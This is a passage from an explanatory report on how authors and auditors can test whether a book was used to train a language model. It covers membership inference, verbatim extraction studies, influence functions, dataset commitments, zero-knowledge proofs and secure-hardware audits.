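*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Its vocabulary consists of strings that were common in the data used to build it, and many companies publish it so that customers can check their bills. OpenAI's tokenizers include "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name, which suggests that the data contained a lot of text from Reddit. The best version of the paper's test had an AUC of 0.771 on a tokenizer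 with 200,000 tokens, and it worked better for larger datasets. The test could give the owner of a large website a reason to investigate, but a single novel is unlikely to affect the vocabulary. Developers also reuse tokenizers, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a string in the vocabulary may come from an older model's data.

### Reproducing long passages

If a model can reproduce several hundred words of a novel, testers have little need for a subtle statistical test. Researchers call such reproduction "extraction" and usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be common phrases. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as sound evidence of training if the passage is long and distinctive and the tester did not supply the wording. A model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by luck, because so many other continuations are possible.

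Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights are public for memorized passages from 200 books. They went through each book in overlapping steps and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it looks, since a model that gave every correct token a probability of about 87 per cent would only just reach it (0.87^50 ≈ 0.001).

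The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* the models could reproduce at higher probabilities. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, sued Meta for training its Llama models on his work.

| Model | Book | Share with a probability of at least 1% | Share with a probability of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
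| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The developers trained all three models on Books3, the pirated collection that includes both books. *Sandman Slim* was therefore in the training data, but an extraction test would have found almost no sign of it. A court can treat a long extracted passage as strong evidence of training, but it should not treat a failure to extract one as evidence that the developer did not use the book.

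To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues tried the method where memorisation should have been impossible. They tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data. In one of these books, no passage had a probability above roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Microsoft's Phi-4 on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi-4's training data did not include whole copyrighted books, and the model could reproduce only a few passages, including a quotation from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

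Extracting a passage of a book from a model shows that those words were in the training data, but not that they came from a copy of the book. If the passage is a famous opening line, the developer could reasonably reply that it came from a review. That explanation is much less convincing for dozens of unremarkable pages from the middle of a novel. Even extracting those pages cannot show whether the developer used a licensed or pirated copy.

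Requiring an exact match can also miss clear cases of copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a model that had no chance of producing one passage exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of producing it with up to five tokens changed. A judge would probably still consider the altered passage a copy.

Extraction also works on some commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies. *Harry Potter* was also an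 exception, as most attempts on the eleven in-copyright books they tried recovered no more than 10 per cent.

Membership inference and extraction do not always identify the same texts. Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract any of the 713 training texts that their membership inference test had correctly identified. Even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. An author can therefore get a positive result from one method and nothing from the other, even when neither is wrong.

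### A disputed claim and what courts have decided

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three leading models, after extra training, could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books that were not in the extra training data. The paper concludes that this contradicts developers' claims that models do not store copies of their training data.

Cooper (2026), who led the 2025 study of 200 books, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the 85 to 90 per cent figure is invalid because it counts any run of five matching words. A phrase like "at the end of the" could come from almost any book. The researchers who reported the figure also collected roughly 100 times as much output as there was text in each book, which gave common phrases many chances to match, and what they told the models about each passage may have given away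 some of the wording. They did not run the same test on books the models could not have trained on. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine.

Cooper is not a neutral critic, having helped develop rival measures. But other researchers could settle much of the dispute by repeating the analysis with a 37-word minimum and suitable controls. The result matters outside research because people considering lawsuits had contacted Cooper about using the paper as evidence.

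Proof of training would not by itself win a copyright case. Ahmed and colleagues report that American courts, in a case against Meta and in the Anthropic lawsuit over pirated books, found that training can be fair use, with limitations. Both courts noted that the writers who sued had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. In a case that the music rights organisation GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that both a memorised work inside a model and the copies the model produces can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2026.

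Extraction can therefore give an author evidence that the developer used her work and that the model contains or produces a copy of it. Courts may still ask how much effort it takes to get the text out, and whether the result could replace buying the book. Cooper and colleagues add that the amount of text that can be extracted varies widely between books, which complicates class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many. For example, showing that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* would do little to help Kadrey.

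## What can be traced or proved when the developer cooperates?

A developer that has kept its training data can search it for a particular novel, which is much more reliable than testing the finished model for traces of the book. It can also look for documents that match one of the model's answers or influenced it. If it wants to keep its data and model secret, cryptography or secure hardware can let outsiders check some of its claims without seeing either. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

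### Finding matching passages

Training data attribution links a model's output to the training documents that match it or influenced it. The simplest approach is to search for identical wording. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, offers a tool that does this for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which for one of these models searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

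Reading all that text for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. This lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "the cat sat", the order would be "cat sat", "sat", "the cat sat". To find a phrase, a program can look at the middle of the list, see whether the phrase comes earlier or later, discard the other half, and repeat with the half that remains. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 43 comparisons. If the full phrase is missing, the program can check the entries on either side of where it would be to see how much of its beginning does appear.

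OLMoTrace handles each answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages made of the rarest combinations of tokens, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages and extracts from the same document.
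5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps averaged 4.46 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens. The tool needs no GPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI models, but its index files are kept on 40 terabytes of fast storage. A user who reads in an answer that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a training document containing those words and often follow a link to the original web page.

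Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. Suppose a sentence appears on 500 web pages. The tool shows ten of them, but the model might have written the same sentence even if the developer had removed all ten from the training data. The model might also have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently, which the search would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem with code. When the researchers renamed a program's variables, OLMoTrace could match only short fragments, which many documents shared, and it often failed to rank the true source first.

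### Estimating a document's influence

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every document would mean billions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. If a developer trained a model on n documents, the effect of removing one of them is roughly:

change in loss on the answer ≈ (1/n) × (gradient for the answer) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the document)

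A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients change as the weights move. The calculation uses its inverse, H⁻¹, to estimate how far the weights would shift without the document. A positive result means removing the document would make the answer less likely.

The formula is easiest to check on a model with a single weight. Suppose the model always guesses the same number, and its loss is half the squared error. It was trained on 100 numbers with an average of 5, so its best guess is 5. To estimate how removing a 9 from the data would affect the loss on an 8, we need the gradients for both numbers, which are 5 − 9 = −4 and 5 − 8 = −3. H is 1, so the formula gives (−4 × −3)/100 = 0.12. Retraining without the 9 would lower the guess to 4.96 and raise the loss by 0.122, very close to the estimate.

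The formula is much harder to apply to language models. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which is a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. Researchers therefore use approximations, the simplest of which leaves out the Hessian. The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop earlier.

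Researchers often test the estimates by training many models on random parts of the data and comparing the predicted ranking of the losses with the actual one. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, used 100 random halves of a dataset. The best published result is from Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025), which calculates influence through the whole training run instead of relying on the finished weights. When they removed random 1 per cent portions of the data used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. Earlier methods did no better than guessing. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that the calculation takes about as much computing as training itself and must be repeated for each answer.

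Estimates that need less computation have a mixed record. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts in the training data, such as replacing Italy with Canada. For each method, they removed the ten examples it rated most influential and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler methods had.

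Broader behaviour is harder to change by removing data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four language models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. They deleted or doubled the weight of the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples that influence functions rated most helpful or most harmful to this behaviour. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Rewriting the responses in these examples had a much stronger effect than rewriting those in random examples, so influence functions had found relevant examples but had not reliably predicted what removing them would do. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also found that filtering out the examples behind habits such as bold formatting often made little difference.

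One likely reason is that many documents teach the same thing, so the model can learn it from those that remain. A model's loss can also change slightly without affecting its behavior, which may be why *MAGIC* looks so much more successful.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether documents with high influence scores were relevant. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and selected test sentences that only the model with the full data got right. For each test sentence, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence. For test sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of these training sentences contained the pattern. For words like "himself", at most 30 per cent did, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary keyword search.

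For facts, it was at most 35 per cent. Many of the other sentences were loosely related to the fact. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, some mentioned Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on these scores could lead to unfair compensation. A company that paid authors according to influence might pay the wrong ones.

### Committing to a dataset

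A developer can let outsiders check some claims without giving them its data. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. For example, it can add a secret random number to the file and publish a hash of the result. The developer cannot later substitute another file without changing the hash, and the random number stops outsiders from identifying the file by hashing their guesses. A developer can commit to a model's weights the same way.

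Suppose a novelist wants proof that her e-book is not in a dataset of six files. The developer hashes each file, sorts the hashes and commits to the sorted list. Shortened to four digits, the hashes are:

0413, 1920, 3358, 4702, 6185, 9047

The hash of her e-book is 5230. If it were in the list, it would come between 4702 and 6185. To show that it is absent, the developer proves that the committed list is in order and that those two hashes are next to each other. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing any of the six hashes.

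Suppose the file with the hash 1920 is her novel with the copyright page removed. Its hash is unrelated to 5230, so the developer's proof is still valid even though almost the entire book is in the dataset. The proof would also be valid if the developer had joined her novel to 1,000 others in one large file. Because the proof rules out only one exact file, it can't assure the novelist that the dataset contains no version of her work.

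The commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained the model only on these six files. Someone has to connect the dataset to the weights to show that.

### Checking a record of the training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a "proof-of-training-data", in which the developer gives a trusted verifier its data, code and saved copies of the model. The procedure has four main steps:

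1. Before training, the developer combines the hashes of all the data into a number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data would change both, so it is very hard to invent a false dataset that leads to the same finished model.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights as checkpoints.
3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the data used just before it unusually well. Models temporarily memorise recent data, so a made-up checkpoint usually fails this test.
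4. The verifier repeats any suspicious parts of the training and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoints.

The researchers simulated several ways of cheating, mostly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. The tests detected when a developer had joined two training runs together and when it had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. Retraining also revealed undisclosed data when it made up 5 per cent of the data between two checkpoints and came from a different kind of source.

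That 5 per cent was about 25 million tokens. A novel of 130,000 tokens is nearly 200 times smaller, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. Their method is better suited to checking claims about the amount or general type of data. They also describe their tests as practical checks that a clever developer might evade, so the tests do not amount to proof. The verifier needs access to the data and weights, and hardware that can repeat parts of the training.

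### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted verifier. The developer turns a calculation into equations and proves that they all hold without revealing the numbers in them. For example, to prove that it correctly rounded a/c to the whole number b, it can prove that:

2a + c = 2bc + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

If it rounded 17/5 to 3, the equation becomes 39 = 30 + 9, so r is 9, which is in the permitted range of 0 to 9. If it had claimed 4, r would have to be −1, and the proof would fail. Training even a small model takes an enormous number of such calculations.

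*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its data, proves that it carried out each training step correctly, and commits to the finished weights. Someone else can then submit a question about the data or model, written as a program. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

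One such program compares the features of a copyrighted picture with those of every training image. Unlike a hash, this could detect an edited copy, but someone has to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. Auditing a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, or about 10 cents an image. At that rate, auditing the 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B would cost about $600 million.

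Proving training takes longer. At the highest precision tested, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, though checking the proof took only about 10 milliseconds. Another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step on a model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps that Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2 would take about six months, even for a model with a twelfth as many weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the difficulty to the length and complexity of training and to its use of random choices.

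Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this burden by proving a finished model's test result instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, they estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds to make and less than half a second to check. They got these figures by timing separate operations on artificial data and adding up the results, so a complete proof could take longer.

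In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described such proofs as impractical for models with tens of billions of weights. The new estimates make short tests of fairly large models look more feasible. However, Liang and colleagues' method proves nothing about what data the developer used, although they call it a "proof of training".

### Audits inside secure hardware

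Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip also signs a statement of which program it is running, a process known as attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to run a test without the developer seeing the questions or the auditor seeing the model:

1. The chip starts a publicly known program and signs a hash of it.
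2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends its encrypted test.
3. The program decrypts both inside the protected area and runs the test.
4. The chip signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test, and the program publishes this statement.
5. When people later use the model on similar hardware, they can check that it is the one the auditor tested.

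The last step addresses a weakness of many audits, which is that a company could show the auditor one model and sell another.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on AWS hardware that did not support GPUs. They had to compress the model, and the share of questions it got right on a general knowledge test fell from 59 to 51 per cent. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the protection and $0.12 on a GPU. The protection therefore slightly more than doubled the cost, and running without a GPU multiplied it by about 22.

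Newer hardware largely solves that problem. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combined a secure Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and could attest to training as well as testing. Their system records hashes of the training data, the settings and the finished model. They trained GPT-2 this way and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights. Common operations took less than 11 per cent longer than on the same secure hardware without these records. However, one analysis of a collection of books took 9.6 hours instead of 5.5 when the program hashed the data as it read it from disk. Their experiments used a single GPU, while developers train the largest models on thousands. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer chips can also encrypt the links between GPUs, which removes one obstacle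 to using this method on larger models.

Secure hardware requires everyone to trust the companies that make it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack these chips, and Chantasantitam and colleagues do not try to protect against physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to a computer's memory. That is a serious gap if the developer owns the machines and has a reason to cheat. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when people want to trust only the cryptography, and secure hardware when they are willing to trust its maker.

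| Method | What it supports | What others must trust | Largest model tested | Extra time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The training record fits the stated data | The verifier, who sees everything | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any retraining |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The committed data produced the committed model | The cryptography | 3.5 million weights | Up to 328 seconds per image for each training step |
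| Liang and colleagues | The committed model got a stated score | The cryptography | 13 billion weights (estimate) | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, plus about half an hour to commit to the model |
| Schnabl and colleagues | A particular model got a stated score on a particular test | AWS | 8 billion weights, compressed | 2.2 times the cost of the same kind of processor |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Particular data and settings produced a model | Intel, NVIDIA and whoever can physically reach the machine | 124 million weights trained, 8 billion fine-tuned | Under 11% for common operations |

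### What a valid proof leaves open

These methods can support a claim that someone carried out a computation on certain data, but they can't establish that the developer had the right to use the data. A developer could prove that every file in its dataset has a permissive licence label, even if some of the labels are false. Books3 had a permissive licence label and contained pirated books. To check the labels, an auditor would have to look at contracts or ask the rights-holders, who may never have heard of the dataset.

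Proving a test's result also doesn't make the test a good one. A developer could prove that its hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.95 on a sample of local applicants, but the tool might still treat applicants from abroad unfairly. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use their method to check a model's loss on a particular text, as a sign that the developer trained the model on it. The auditor could then be certain of the loss, but the conclusion that the model was trained on the text would be no more reliable than any other membership inference.

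Proofs about one model also do not show whether the developer has others, and an auditor would need to know this to reach Brundage and colleagues' highest AI Assurance Level. A company could commit to its safest model, prove everything the auditor asked about it, and never mention a more dangerous one that its staff were already using. To find that model, the auditor would need other evidence, such as records of how the company had used its chips.
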